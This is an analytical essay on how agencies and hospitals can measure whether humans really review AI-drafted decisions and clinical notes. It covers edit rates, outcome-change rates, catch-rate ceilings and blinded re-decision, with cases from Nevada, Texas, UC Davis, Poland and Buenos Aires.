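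Raters are likely to disagree a lot unless they share written instructions. In a preliminary study by Shi and colleagues, three raters judged 52 software repairs. When each rater used criteria they had written alone, agreement between pairs (kappa) ranged from 0.19 to 0.39. When pairs used the same criteria, it ranged from 0.53 to 0.84. Instructions for coding decisions would need to settle cases such as changed dates and shortened explanations. A changed date would count as a change to a finding of fact, even if it does not affect the payment. A shortened explanation would count as a change of reasons only if a step in the reasoning was removed.

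Hand-coding is also slow. If two coders each spend ten minutes on every decision in a sample of 200, the work takes about 67 hours in total. If adjudicators substantively revise 2% of drafts, that sample will contain about four substantive revisions. The agency can find more by oversampling decisions with edits in the outcome or the findings, as long as it corrects for the oversampling when it calculates the overall rate.

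A language model could sort thousands of edits overnight. In the Google study, a model proposed the categories, but people refined them and assigned each edit to a category. If an agency lets a model assign the categories, it has to check the results against human coding on a sample that it did not use to write the model's instructions.

Overall accuracy is the wrong measure for a classifier that separates substantive revisions from surface edits when substantive revisions are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 edited passages contain a substantive revision. A classifier that labels every passage a surface edit is 98% accurate but finds none of them. A better one might find 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, which is 49 passages, so only 27% of its flags would be correct. That is good enough to pick out passages for a person to read, but the raw count of 67 flags would be more than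 three times the true number of substantive revisions.

The validation sample must include hard cases. The model that judged software repairs reached a kappa of 0.75 on the 81 repairs where all human raters had agreed from the start, but only 0.57 on the full set of 115. An agency that tested its classifier only on obvious edits would get a similarly inflated score.

Even perfect classification would cover only what the adjudicator changed, not the mistakes he overlooked.

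### Judges who signed prosecutors' drafts

Lawyers were comparing draft decisions with the signed versions before language models could write them. In Texas, a prisoner on death row can challenge the conviction or sentence in the trial court. The prosecution and the defence each submit proposed findings of fact and conclusions of law, and the judge must then issue written findings. *The Problem of “Rubber-Stamping” in State Capital Habeas Proceedings* (Steiker, Marcus and Posel, 2018) compares what prosecutors proposed with what judges signed, using Harris County documents going back to 1995.

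Complete documents were available for 191 contested sets of findings. In 183 of them (96%), the judge adopted all of the prosecutors' proposals word for word. In 167 of those, the judge left the heading describing the findings as proposed. The other 16 had cosmetic changes, such as a new title. Judges adopted 20,261 of the 21,275 individual proposed findings and conclusions.

That last figure is 95%. The Death Penalty Information Center's summary gives 96% for individual findings, but that seems to be the percentage for whole sets. According to a footnote in the study, Judge Mary Lou Keel crossed out a phrase in each of two findings about a search of a prison cell, yet the study lists her adoption rate as 100%. Two findings among 905 make no difference to the result, but the rounded percentage hides edits that suggest somebody was reading the findings.

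The study also shows that a diff of the whole document can overstate editing. In one case the judge rearranged many of the prosecutors' 228 proposed findings and repeated two of them, which a diff would have counted as heavy editing. Steiker and colleagues saw that every finding came from the prosecution. An agency could check for this by having its tool number the findings in each draft and then comparing them one by one with those in the final text.

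Steven Butler's case is harder to classify. The state's expert had testified that Butler was not intellectually disabled. After a settlement barred the expert from such evaluations, the appeals court told the trial court to reconsider. The prosecutors' new findings mostly just deleted the word "credible" from references to the expert's affidavit, in at least 19 places, and the judge signed them unchanged. A coder could reasonably call those deletions substantive because they withdraw a judgment about a witness, but the court still relied on the affidavit and the outcome stayed the same.

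The study also uses evidence other than copied text. One judge signed 105 findings the day after the prosecutors filed them. Another signed findings in a case that was not hers. In Anthony Medina's case, the judge adopted 254 findings that misspelled the name of one of his trial lawyers throughout. The findings also relied on the other lawyer's claim that he had left out Medina's good jail record for tactical reasons, when the transcript showed that the defence had tried to argue from that record. (Marcus represents Medina in federal court, which the article discloses.) These errors are evidence that the drafts were wrong and that the judges signed them anyway, which a comparison of texts cannot provide.

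The Texas judges adopted the prosecutors' drafts in full nearly every time, although they also had opposing proposals from the defence. That is suspicious in itself, because prosecutors write to win. The same figures would be less suspicious if the drafts had come from a neutral tool.

### When the edit rate becomes a target

An agency embarrassed by low edit rates might order its adjudicators to edit more. Axon's Draft One, which drafts police reports, already has a setting that requires a minimum amount of editing. A 10% minimum would require changing 90 words in a 900-word draft.

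A referee could reach 90 without opening the case file by moving a 45-word paragraph, by replacing "claimant" with "appellant" throughout and trimming the section on appeal rights, or by asking a chatbot to rephrase the findings. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working well once people have to meet it as a target. Before the rule, an edit rate of zero at least identified decisions that nobody had revised, but it would no longer do so once referees made superficial edits to reach the target.

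Steiker and colleagues warned that even if a law required Texas judges to write independent findings, courts could keep "merely tinkering with state-proposed findings" and present them as their own. Some judges had already put a new title on the prosecutors' document without any such law.

The software can also raise the edit rate. In the Google study, deletions were by far the most common type of edit, because the model tended to write too much. A vendor could help referees meet their quota by adding a redundant paragraph to every draft, which they would then spend time deleting. Without a quota, the vendor would want a low edit rate to advertise as proof that the drafts are accurate, though someone filing a complaint could cite the same 2% as proof of rubber-stamping.

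The quota would do the most harm to a referee who checks the exhibits and finds that the draft is right. She would still have to change 90 correct words, and any change could introduce a mistake.

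## What edit rates from AI medical scribes can and cannot show

Nevada has published no edit rates for its AI-drafted decisions, but researchers at several hospitals have measured how much doctors change AI-drafted notes. The drafts come from an ambient scribe, software that listens to a medical appointment and writes it up. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. A microphone picks up the conversation, speech recognition turns it into a transcript that separates the speakers, and a language model drafts a note from the transcript, sometimes also using the patient's existing record. The doctor reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and approves it.

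Dictation software only types what a doctor deliberately says to it. An ambient scribe also interprets a conversation, so it can leave out details, attribute a remark to the wrong person or make something up, as *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out. Nevada's tool can make the same errors when it turns a hearing transcript into findings of fact.

The scribe software stores the draft note and the patient's health record holds the signed text, so researchers can match the two afterwards. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) started from 98,311 pairs of drafted and final sections. The recording of the visit is often deleted much sooner than the notes. UC Davis Health in California chose to delete recordings within 10 days, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UC Davis uses patient feedback to guide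 AI scribe rollout*. After that, a researcher can still see what the doctor changed but can't hear what people said during the visit.

### The UC Davis pilot

In July and August 2024, 31 UC Davis physicians volunteered to try an ambient scribe, which drafted 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports how much the physicians edited the drafts and how often they were wrong.

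The vendor calculated each note's edit rate by counting the words a physician added, deleted or substituted and dividing that count by the length of the final note. Because of technical problems, it could supply this figure for only 960 notes, or 12.7% of the total. The median edit rate was 9.0%, and the middle half of the notes fell between 2.5% and 21.9%. Physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited.

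Individual physicians' average edit rates ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Personal style probably explains some of this variation, as it explained most of the variation in the trial with research abstracts. Medical specialty may matter too. The median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in ear, nose and throat medicine, although the second figure is based on only 21 notes. Family practice and internal medicine supplied 935 of the 960 notes, so the overall median mostly describes general-medicine physicians who volunteered.

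The physicians checked 356 drafts from their own appointments for errors, usually on the same day. They found omissions in 18.0% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and bias in 1.1%. In 9.3%, the software misattributed something said during the visit or included a remark it should have left out. The physicians rated how dangerous each error would be if nobody corrected it, from 0 to 5. In 19 drafts (5.3%), at least one error scored 4 or 5. One of these drafts stated wrongly that the patient had diabetes, and another left out a CT scan the doctor had discussed. But 242 drafts (68%) received a perfect score.

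Doctors signed almost 15% of the notes without edits, but this is poor evidence that they were tempted to stop checking. Medical Economics (2026) cited the figure in a commentary arguing that a tool which is nearly always right creates that temptation. The temptation may well be real, but if about two-thirds of the drafts had nothing wrong with them, careful doctors could have left far more than 15% alone. Assuming the two samples were similar, doctors seem to have edited many notes that contained no error.

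### Why the pilot gives no catch rate

Multiplying the two results assumes that physicians leave drafts with serious errors unedited as often as other drafts. On that assumption, if 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error and physicians leave 14.9% unedited, a serious error went straight into the patient's record in 0.8% of notes, or about 60 of the 7,545.

The multiplication assumes that serious errors are equally common in edited and unedited notes. The pilot provides no evidence for this, because Taylor and colleagues did not link the error ratings to the editing figures. For every 1,000 notes, the same two percentages (53 notes with serious errors and 149 unedited notes) fit all of these cases:

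| Where the serious errors are | In unedited notes | In edited notes | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians leave only safe drafts alone | 0 | 53 | 100% |
| Errors are spread evenly | 8 | 45 | 85% |
| Physicians edit only safe drafts | 53 | 0 | 0% |

The last row is far-fetched, but the data do not rule it out. Even the first row gives only a maximum, because a physician can edit a note without correcting its error, for example by fixing the spelling of a drug but overlooking the false diabetes diagnosis.

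Comparing the 19 seriously flawed drafts with their signed versions would not have solved the problem either. The physicians who rated the drafts also had to correct them, so the 19 include only drafts whose errors they noticed. A catch rate based on those errors would almost automatically be close to 100%. The physicians were also deliberately looking for errors, which they might not do in routine work.

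Independent reviewers would have to count the errors before and after the doctor's review. O'Kane and colleagues cite a comparison in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* cautions against applying evidence from older speech-recognition systems to every current tool. A doctor can check a dictated note against her own words, but she can't do that for sentences in an AI scribe's draft that nobody spoke.

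### What clinicians change, and why

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the content of the edits in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* They used a Myers diff to compare the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, and grouped the changes into 713 edit units, each containing the sentences that a change affected. Eight coders labelled the units using 11 codes, and a unit could receive several.

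Most edits concerned clinical content. Tests, procedures and related orders came up in 40.0% of the units, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Terminology changes came up in 11.6% and style changes in 7.2%. In one example, a clinician replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with "500 mg".

These results don't necessarily show that reviewers make substantive revisions, because the codes record only the subject of an edit, and the draft need not have been wrong. Adding "at night" after "cramping" counts as a symptom edit. None of the 11 codes covers moving or condensing text, which clinicians did often, so deleting a duplicate sentence about a drug could presumably count as a medication edit. Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the clinicians' changes were correct. They also sampled only notes with edits, so the study can't show how often clinicians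 leave a draft unchanged.

An agency could not use the codebook unchanged. It classifies a change from "due to" to "likely due to" as stylistic, but in the packer's appeal, changing "the supervisor agreed" to "the supervisor probably agreed" alters a finding of fact and could affect who wins. Agreement between the Irvine coders was also only moderate, with an average kappa of 0.568 after training and two rounds of practice. Coders of benefit decisions might agree more often if they had fewer categories.

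To tell a correction from a new mistake, coders also need the evidence behind the draft, which for a ruling would be the exhibits. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) describes a language model that labels doctors' edits to AI-drafted hospital discharge summaries. It receives the draft, the final text and all the notes from before the patient's discharge. Its instructions state that a doctor's edit may introduce an error, add unsupported information or change only the style. These summaries are drafted from written records, so they resemble Nevada's drafts more than a scribe's notes do.

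The Irvine group then interviewed 30 clinicians in January and February 2026 about why they edit AI-drafted notes (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*). Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. More mentioned specialist detail (25), billing, legal and evidentiary requirements (25), or making the note professional and quick to read (26).

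Some errors were alarming, such as a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. Other edits had little to do with errors. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", for legal protection in case the patient turned out to have it. A neurosurgeon made sure notes stated how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, because insurers require this before approving an operation.

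These answers help explain why edits about clinical content were so common. The neurosurgeon's addition is clinical content, but it was added to satisfy an insurer. But the interview counts record how many people mentioned a reason, not how many edits it accounts for, so they cannot show how many of the 713 units were corrections and how many were paperwork.

According to the interview paper, the group's earlier quantitative study, *From conversation to chart* (2026), found that clinicians edited most notes before signing, edited the assessment and plan most intensively, and made the notes slightly shorter. The assessment and plan contains the diagnosis and next steps, so it is the part of a note most like a ruling's reasons and outcome.

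The sentence counts in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* also suggest that clinicians shortened the drafts. Across 62,811 drafted sections, clinicians deleted 216,199 sentences, inserted 165,939 and replaced 52,542. The researchers excluded sections that had no final text or were missing the clinician's specialty. If a section had no final text because the clinician discarded the whole draft, the counts omit the heaviest edits. An agency could make the same mistake by excluding cases in which an adjudicator rejected the draft and wrote the decision from scratch.

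### What the drafts left out

Doctors in the emergency department of St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne mostly added text when they edited an AI scribe's drafts. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026) compared the transcript, draft and final note for 248 visits over four weeks in 2025. The scribe wrote about 44,500 words for twenty doctors, who added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274. The median per note was 50 words added and none deleted.

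The word counts that Akhlaghi and colleagues report do not quite add up. The draft words plus the additions, minus the deletions, come to about 60,000, but the reported total for the final notes is 54,140. The software that compared the texts may have missed some deletions or counted some additions twice. If missed deletions explain the whole gap, additions would still outnumber deletions by about two to one.

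The researchers used a language model to check each of the doctors' 872 additions against the transcript. The added information was already there in 722 cases (83%), so the doctors were mostly restoring things that someone had said and the draft had left out. In the section giving the doctor's impression of the case, the share was 95.5%.

An edit rate alone would not have revealed this. Additions could also have come from an examination that nobody described aloud, or from test results that arrived later. But even with the transcripts, the study found only the omissions that doctors repaired. To find the others, someone would have to go through each transcript and list what should be in the note, then look for it in the final version. (The vendor supplied the software and appears among the authors' affiliations, which is a reason for caution about the claimed time savings.)

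### From the clinic to the hearing room

The comparison between doctors and referees is limited because a doctor has usually made her decision before she sees the draft, although both are present for the conversation it describes. In slides that the National Academies published with John Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice* in April 2026, the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany described a patient with serious side effects from the drug tacrolimus. They decided to stop it, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." A doctor can recognise that mistake without opening the file, because she knows what she decided.

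The packer's referee may have formed a view at the hearing, but Nevada's tool gives him a recommendation before he has written down his own. He also didn't witness the disputed agreement between the packer and her supervisor; he heard testimony about a text message. Even a reliable measure of how often doctors catch errors would therefore probably overstate how often referees do.

A clinical note also has no single outcome. It may cover a painful knee, a prescription and a referral, and a mistake about the prescription need not affect the rest. In a ruling, one wrong finding can undermine the reasons and reverse the result. The 5.3% of notes with potentially serious errors is therefore not an estimate of the error rate for drafts in benefit appeals.

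Referees and doctors also have different reasons to edit. Referees don't bill insurers by the complexity of a hearing, and they have no reason to change "pain" to "myalgia". If billing, specialist vocabulary and the style of medical records account for much of the editing in hospitals, referees could check their drafts as carefully as doctors do and still have a lower edit rate. Referees may have their own reasons to edit, such as protecting a decision against appeal, but there seem to be no published figures on these. So a hospital's 9% edit rate can't serve as a benchmark for an agency.

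Omissions are hard to spot in clinical notes too, as O'Kane and colleagues point out. Some software lets a doctor highlight a passage in the note and see the matching part of the transcript. This helps the doctor check what the note says, but a missing statement can't be highlighted. For the referee, the missing fact may not be in the transcript either, because it may come from an exhibit that nobody read aloud. A ruling can also properly leave out evidence that makes no difference, so a coder would have to decide whether each omission mattered.

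The same case can involve both an AI-scribed note and an AI-drafted decision. The slides came from a workshop on medical records in Social Security disability evaluations, where doctors' notes serve as evidence. Lee, an emergency physician, warned that if a scribe omits a symptom and the physician signs anyway, the omission enters the legal record, and the next AI summary may treat an error in the note as confirmed history. An adjudicator could then compare her draft with the exhibits and find no discrepancy.

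The person affected can also check the text. UC Davis patients can read their notes and request corrections, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and they know what they told the doctor. The packer was at her hearing too, and she would notice if the decision ignored her text message. She probably has a stronger incentive to read the decision than most patients have to read their notes, since it determines whether she gets paid. But she would have to appeal to get an error fixed, while a patient can simply ask for a correction.

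### When the edit rate falls

Reviewers' habits can change as they get used to a tool, so a single pilot may not show how they will behave a year later. Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, studied physicians in a large American health network as they gained access to Abridge, a commercial scribe. The physicians accepted about 80 to 90% of the AI-generated text unmodified throughout, and the share rose with experience. They also became more likely to keep a drafted note at all, by about 5 percentage points after two to five months and 12 points after six to twelve, compared with their first month.

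Physicians kept the note in only 29% of sessions, so the high acceptance figures cover only drafts they had already chosen to keep. A referee who must act on every draft has less opportunity to discard bad ones quietly.

Aslim and colleagues interpret the rising acceptance as learning. Experienced physicians rated the notes slightly more favourably, and the researchers think these physicians had learned to structure appointments so that the scribe worked better. The Irvine interviews support part of this, as clinicians described saying things aloud so that the software would record them, such as "It looks like there's a rash on your right arm" when a patient pointed. A referee could similarly summarise the disputed facts at the end of a hearing, and would then have less to correct.

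But physicians who had stopped reading carefully would also accept more text, and might well give it good ratings. This is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. If every correction fixes a wrong draft, the share of drafts that reviewers correct equals the draft error rate multiplied by the catch rate. In this invented example, the share falls from 8% to 4% for two different reasons:

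| | Drafts that are wrong | Wrong drafts caught | Drafts corrected | Wrong decisions signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| Later, with better drafts | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1% |
| Later, with weaker attention | 10% | 40% | 4% | 6% |

The agency would see the same fall in corrections in both cases. It would sign half as many wrong decisions as before if the drafts had improved, but three times as many if referees had become less attentive. Both changes can happen together, since referees who rarely find a mistake have less reason to keep looking. Edit rates can also fall because referees get used to the tool's phrasing and stop rewriting it, even if they miss no more errors than before.

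The timing of a fall in the edit rate may help explain it. Abridge's models do not learn automatically from physicians' edits; the company improves them through tested releases. A sudden drop after a release would suggest better drafts, while a slow decline between releases would suggest that the users had changed. They might be speaking more clearly for the software, caring less about style or paying less attention. Independent reviewers could distinguish these explanations only by estimating the draft error rate at regular intervals, using recordings and other evidence. At the network in the Abridge study, the audio and transcript would be available for 30 days.

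Taylor and colleagues propose that hospitals monitor the percentages of heavily edited and unedited notes to detect changes in physicians' vigilance early. This takes few resources and is better than monitoring the average amount of editing, which could stay the same while both groups grew. A rise in heavily edited notes would be a useful sign that something had gone wrong with the software or that it was serving a new specialty badly. A rise in unedited notes is more ambiguous, for the reasons in the table.

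The proposal also needs to allow for chance. The median physician in the pilot produced 169 notes in two months. With 14.9% unedited, about 25 would have no changes, but chance alone could easily move that number from 16 to 34. The percentage would swing more for a referee who signs fewer decisions, so a monthly alarm for each person would often go off by chance.

UC Davis is also investigating how the vendor's editing figures correlate with physicians' ratings of the drafts. That would connect the two halves of the pilot, but the comparison will be flawed if physicians keep rating their own notes. A physician who skims her drafts will make few edits and report few errors, so the drafts will look excellent in the data and her low edit rate will look justified.

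An agency could still use the proposal to choose which decisions to check. Each month, it could have independent reviewers decide afresh a random sample of the cases with unedited decisions and a smaller random sample of those with edited ones. If the share of unedited decisions doubled and the reviewers found no more mistakes among them than before, the agency would have good reason to think the drafts had improved.

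## How often the outcome changes between draft and decision

Unlike a clinical note, a benefit decision has a single outcome, so an agency can measure changes to it without comparing the wording. The outcome-change rate is the share of drafts whose proposed outcome differs from the outcome in the final decision. If a referee receives 400 drafts and changes the outcome in 12, her rate is 3%.

This measure correctly counts Anna's two-word reversal as a substantive revision and excludes Ben's 300 words of plainer phrasing. It misses corrections to findings that don't change the payment, so it covers only one kind of substantive revision, though it is the kind claimants care about most.

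### What counts as a different outcome

Comparing only the outcome labels can miss changes. Nevada's tool, for example, can recommend approving, denying or modifying a claim. Suppose the draft modifies a claimant's claim to pay her $300 a week from 1 March, and the referee modifies it to pay her from 15 March. Both outcomes are labelled "modify", so a program that compares only the labels will record no change, although she has lost two weeks' money. It is safer to count any difference in whether the claimant gets paid, how much, or for which weeks. The agency should then report full reversals separately, so that nobody mistakes a corrected start date for one.

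An appeal can also raise several issues. The packer's appeal might cover the alleged misconduct, a late filing and a demand that she repay earlier benefits. If 100 appeals have three issues each, and referees change one issue in six of the appeals, they have changed 6% of decisions but only 2% of issues. An agency can report either figure if it says which one it is using. The count should also include drafts that a referee discarded before writing her own decision, comparing the outcome in the draft with the one she reached.

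The agency also needs to record whether each change was from denial to award or from award to denial. With only a single total, it could miss a referee who corrects drafts that wrongly go against employers but never those that wrongly go against workers.

### Two referees with the same rate

In the invented figures for falling edit rates, every change corrected a wrong draft. Real adjudicators also change correct drafts. To allow for this, let d be the outcome-change rate, e the draft error rate, s the catch rate, and f the share of correct drafts that the adjudicator wrongly changes.

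Out of N drafts, eN are wrong, and the adjudicator corrects a share s of them, which makes e·s·N changes. The other (1 − e)N drafts are right, and she changes a share f of those. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

d = e·s + (1 − e)·f

Suppose Carla and Dan each receive 1,000 drafts, of which 8% are wrong. Each changes 40 outcomes.

| | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts received | 80 | 80 |
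| Wrong drafts corrected | 40 | 0 |
| Correct drafts changed | 0 | 40 |
| Outcome-change rate (d) | 4% | 4% |
| Catch rate (s) | 50% | 0% |
| Wrong decisions signed | 40 | 120 |

Carla and Dan have the same outcome-change rate, but Carla halves the number of wrong outcomes. Dan increases it by half, so the claimants and employers in his cases would have done better if he had signed every draft unread.

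The formula assumes only two possible outcomes, so changing a wrong draft always makes it right. When the outcome is an amount or a date, a referee can replace one wrong value with another, which adds to d but not to s.

### What a low rate can prove

The formula has three unknowns on the right, so d alone can't reveal the catch rate. It can set a ceiling on it. The term for wrongly changed drafts can't be negative, which means that d is at least e·s, and therefore

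s ≤ d/e

If 10% of drafts are wrong and the adjudicator changes 2% of outcomes, she catches at most a fifth of the errors. Among 1,000 drafts, 100 would be wrong and she would change 20, so she would sign at least 80 wrong outcomes. This limit also holds when outcomes are amounts, because replacing one wrong figure with another raises the share of outcomes changed without correcting an error.

The argument that few edits prove rubber-stamping lacked a draft error rate for comparison. A 2% change rate proves little by itself, but if 10% of drafts were wrong, most of the errors must have got through. A high change rate doesn't prove that most errors were caught, because the calculation gives only a ceiling on the share caught. That ceiling is 4/8, or 50%, for both Carla and Dan, but Carla caught half of the errors and Dan caught far fewer. When d is as large as e, the ceiling is 100% and the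 agency can't learn anything from it.

Separate ceilings for each direction are more informative. For example, 600 of 1,000 drafts might propose denials, 80 of them wrongly, and 400 might propose awards, 20 of them wrongly. If referees change 20 outcomes, two from denial to award and 18 from award to denial, the ceiling over all drafts is 20% (20/100). The ceiling is 90% (18/20) for wrong awards but only 2.5% (2/80) for wrong denials, so at least 78 of the 80 workers whom the tool wrongly turned down stay turned down.

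When a referee has decided only a few cases, she may have changed no outcomes by chance. Suppose she signs 300 decisions and changes no outcomes. If her long-run rate of changes were 1%, the probability of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the agency can say with 95% confidence that her rate is below about 1%. (Dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit.) If the draft error rate is 10%, she catches at most about a tenth of the errors. After 30 cases without a change, the same calculation only puts her rate below about 10%, so the agency should wait for more cases before accusing her of anything.

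The draft error rate is also uncertain. If independent reviewers find 20 wrong drafts in a sample of 200, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 15%. A cautious agency would divide by 6%. For the referee who left all 300 outcomes unchanged, this raises the maximum share of wrong drafts corrected from a tenth to about a sixth, which is still damningly low.

### Finding out how many drafts are wrong

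Benchmarks for other tools are a poor substitute for measuring the draft error rate. Gizmodo cited research in which commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents, as Nevada's does, gave wrong or misleading answers to 17 to 33 percent of questions. That research tested older systems on legal research questions, and a draft decision can misstate the law and still reach the right result.

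The agency has to estimate the rate from its own cases, by having people decide some of them again without seeing what the tool proposed:

1. Draw a random sample from all drafts, including those that the adjudicator rejected. Decisions that somebody later appealed are not a random sample.
2. Give an experienced adjudicator the hearing recording and the exhibits, but not the draft, the final decision or the name of the person who signed it.
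3. Have her record an outcome, then compare it with the outcome in the draft.
4. Have another adjudicator do the same independently, and send disagreements to a panel.

Blinding matters because a reviewer who has read the draft may drift towards it, just as the original referee may have done.

A single reviewer is not enough, because she makes mistakes too. If she and the tool are each wrong in 5% of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, she will disagree with the draft in about 9.5% of cases. An agency that took this as the draft error rate would nearly double the true rate. With an outcome-change rate of 4%, it would unfairly conclude that its referees catch at most 42% of wrong drafts, when the correct ceiling is 80%. Counting a draft as wrong only if two blinded reviewers both reject it lowers the estimated error rate to about 4.8%. This works less well on hard cases, where the same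 confusing testimony can mislead the tool and both reviewers. When the law allows either answer, the reviewers should be able to say so instead of calling the draft wrong.

If two reviewers each spent three hours per case, a sample of 200 would take 1,200 hours, and a Nevada hearing alone can last five hours. An agency could do this once after each major change to the tool, but probably not every month for every referee.

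The same exercise on decisions that people wrote unaided would give the agency a human error rate for comparison. Amy Perez, who oversaw unemployment modernisation in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that agencies should use these tools only after establishing that they are at least as good as a human. It is hard to see how an agency would establish that without blinded re-decisions of both AI-drafted and unaided decisions.

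### Nevada's 90 percent

According to The Nevada Independent, the 90 percent success rate in Nevada's contract means that state workers deemed the tool's decision correct nine times out of ten. An opinion column in the same publication calls this threshold a "90 percent accuracy rate", but the two rates would be equivalent only if the workers never made a mistake.

If "correct" refers to the outcome, the success rate is the share of drafts whose outcome the workers accept, or 1 − d. A tool could score exactly 90% in very different ways:

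| Drafts that are wrong | Wrong drafts corrected | Correct drafts changed | Outcomes accepted | Wrong decisions signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | None | 90% | 0% |
| 30% | One third | None | 90% | 20% |
| None | (none to correct) | 10% | 90% | 10% |

The acceptance rate can't measure both the tool's accuracy and the reviewers' care at the same time. If reviewers signed every draft unread, Google's tool would show a success rate of 100%. DETR can use the rate to measure accuracy only if it already knows that its reviewers catch nearly every error and seldom change a correct draft, and to measure care only if it already knows how often the tool is wrong.

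Poor accuracy delayed the project's launch, and Sewell told the newspaper that teaching the AI to rule accurately "is taking a lot longer than we thought". The delay suggests that testers were not simply approving every draft. Referees in live use may check drafts less closely, because they are not specifically looking for faults and have many cases to decide, with 30 days for each.

DETR may also have had a better measure available. It tested the tool on old appeals that referees had decided before the tool existed. Those referees never saw the drafts, so DETR could have compared the drafts' outcomes with theirs to estimate roughly how often the drafts were wrong. However, the tool searches a database of past appeals, and if that database included the test cases, the model could have found the original ruling and copied its outcome. DETR hasn't said whether it excluded those cases from the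 database.

A 90% score also means little unless DETR reports what share of appeals end in each outcome. If nine in ten appeals ended in denial, a program that always proposed denial would score 90% and pass.

### The cost of disagreeing

Sewell told Gizmodo in 2024 that DETR would investigate whenever a referee disagreed with a draft. DETR has good reason to do so, since a discrepancy may reveal that the tool is citing the wrong statute. But a referee who is fairly sure that a draft is wrong must weigh changing it against having to explain herself to her employer, when she could avoid an investigation by agreeing. Michele Evermore, a former deputy director for unemployment modernisation policy at the US Department of Labor, was already worried about officials under pressure to clear a backlog who only have to "check a box".

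Something similar seems to have happened in Poland, where job centres began using software in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could overrule the software, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. They rarely overruled it mainly because they had too little time to think each case through, but also because they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later challenged a decision.

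In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, so the low rate did not reflect confidence in the software. If even 10% of the profiles were wrong, clerks corrected at most about a tenth of them. Nobody seems to have measured the true share, and "wrong" is harder to define for a profile than for a benefit decision. The figure doesn't transfer to Nevada because the Polish clerks were choosing a category, not signing a reasoned ruling, though the same fear might be present there.

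DETR could reduce the pressure by investigating agreements too. If it sampled 20 changed outcomes and 20 unchanged ones each month and put the same questions to the referees in both groups, referees who left the draft outcome unchanged could still be questioned. Keeping the results out of performance reviews would also help, so that reporting a fault in the tool doesn't count against the person who found it.

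Jackson Lewis' *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes the 6 October interim version of Colorado's draft rules. These would presume that a tool "materially influenced" a decision if the decision-maker saw the tool's recommendation and the decision matched it. Jackson Lewis, a law firm, writes for employers, but the underlying law also covers public benefits, according to Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions*. After an adverse decision that a tool influenced, the person affected can ask for a review by someone with authority to approve, modify or override the decision.

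The presumption concerns influence rather than carelessness, so it would apply even to a manager who interviewed every candidate and read their files. Organisations could rebut it, and those that wanted to would have a reason to keep evidence of how their staff reached decisions.

### Prometea's perfect record

The best-known acceptance figure for machine-drafted rulings is for Prometea, a system that Buenos Aires's public prosecutors began developing with the University of Buenos Aires in 2017. Prometea matches a new case file to earlier ones, predicts the result and fills in the corresponding document. By October 2018, judges had approved all 33 of its suggested rulings, according to AmCham Chile's *This AI Startup Generates Legal Papers Without Lawyers, and Suggests a Ruling* (2018).

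Prometea drafts the prosecutor's formal opinion on the case, according to Apolitical, and people in the prosecutors' office check the documents before a judge gets them. AmCham Chile's article mentions proofreaders who rarely found errors, but judges would not have seen the errors in any draft that the office corrected or withdrew. The 33 approvals therefore give an outcome-change rate of zero only between the prosecutors' opinion and the judge's ruling. None of these accounts gives the rate between the software's draft and the opinion that a prosecutor signed, which is the stage comparable to a Nevada referee's review.

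Thirty-three rulings is also a small sample. Even if the judges would have changed 9% of such rulings in the long run, there was about a 5% chance that they would approve all 33. The cases were relatively simple ones, such as teachers' claims for reimbursement of classroom supplies. If the software got 5% of them wrong, there was still an 18% chance that all 33 were right, leaving the judges nothing to correct.

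Prometea's other well-known figure, a 96% "success rate", is easy to mistake for an acceptance rate. Corvalán (2020) reports it in *PROMETEA* for predictions in housing, education and employment cases, but does not say how successes were counted. He was deputy attorney general in the office that built the software, and he co-directs the university lab that helped. He gives more detail about traffic accident claims, where the software had to determine whether something had broken the causal link between the accident and the damage. People then read the files and marked its answers.

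In a test on 18 cases, Corvalán counts 17 successes. In two of those, the software correctly passed cases unrelated to traffic accidents to a human. In the other 15, it answered that the causal link was unbroken. A program that always gave that answer would have done at least as well on the 16 predictions. After the developers refined the software's keywords, it got 83 of 86 cases right (96.5%). On 258 rulings from the city of Buenos Aires, it got 73.3% right. Corvalán says the city's courts had supplied none of its training material for this task. By his figures, the link was unbroken in 90.7% of the city's traffic cases, so always answering "unbroken" would probably have been much more accurate than the software.

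These scores come close to estimating 1 − e, the share of predictions that are right, and they show how much such an estimate depends on the mix of cases. None of them measures what an official did with a draft.

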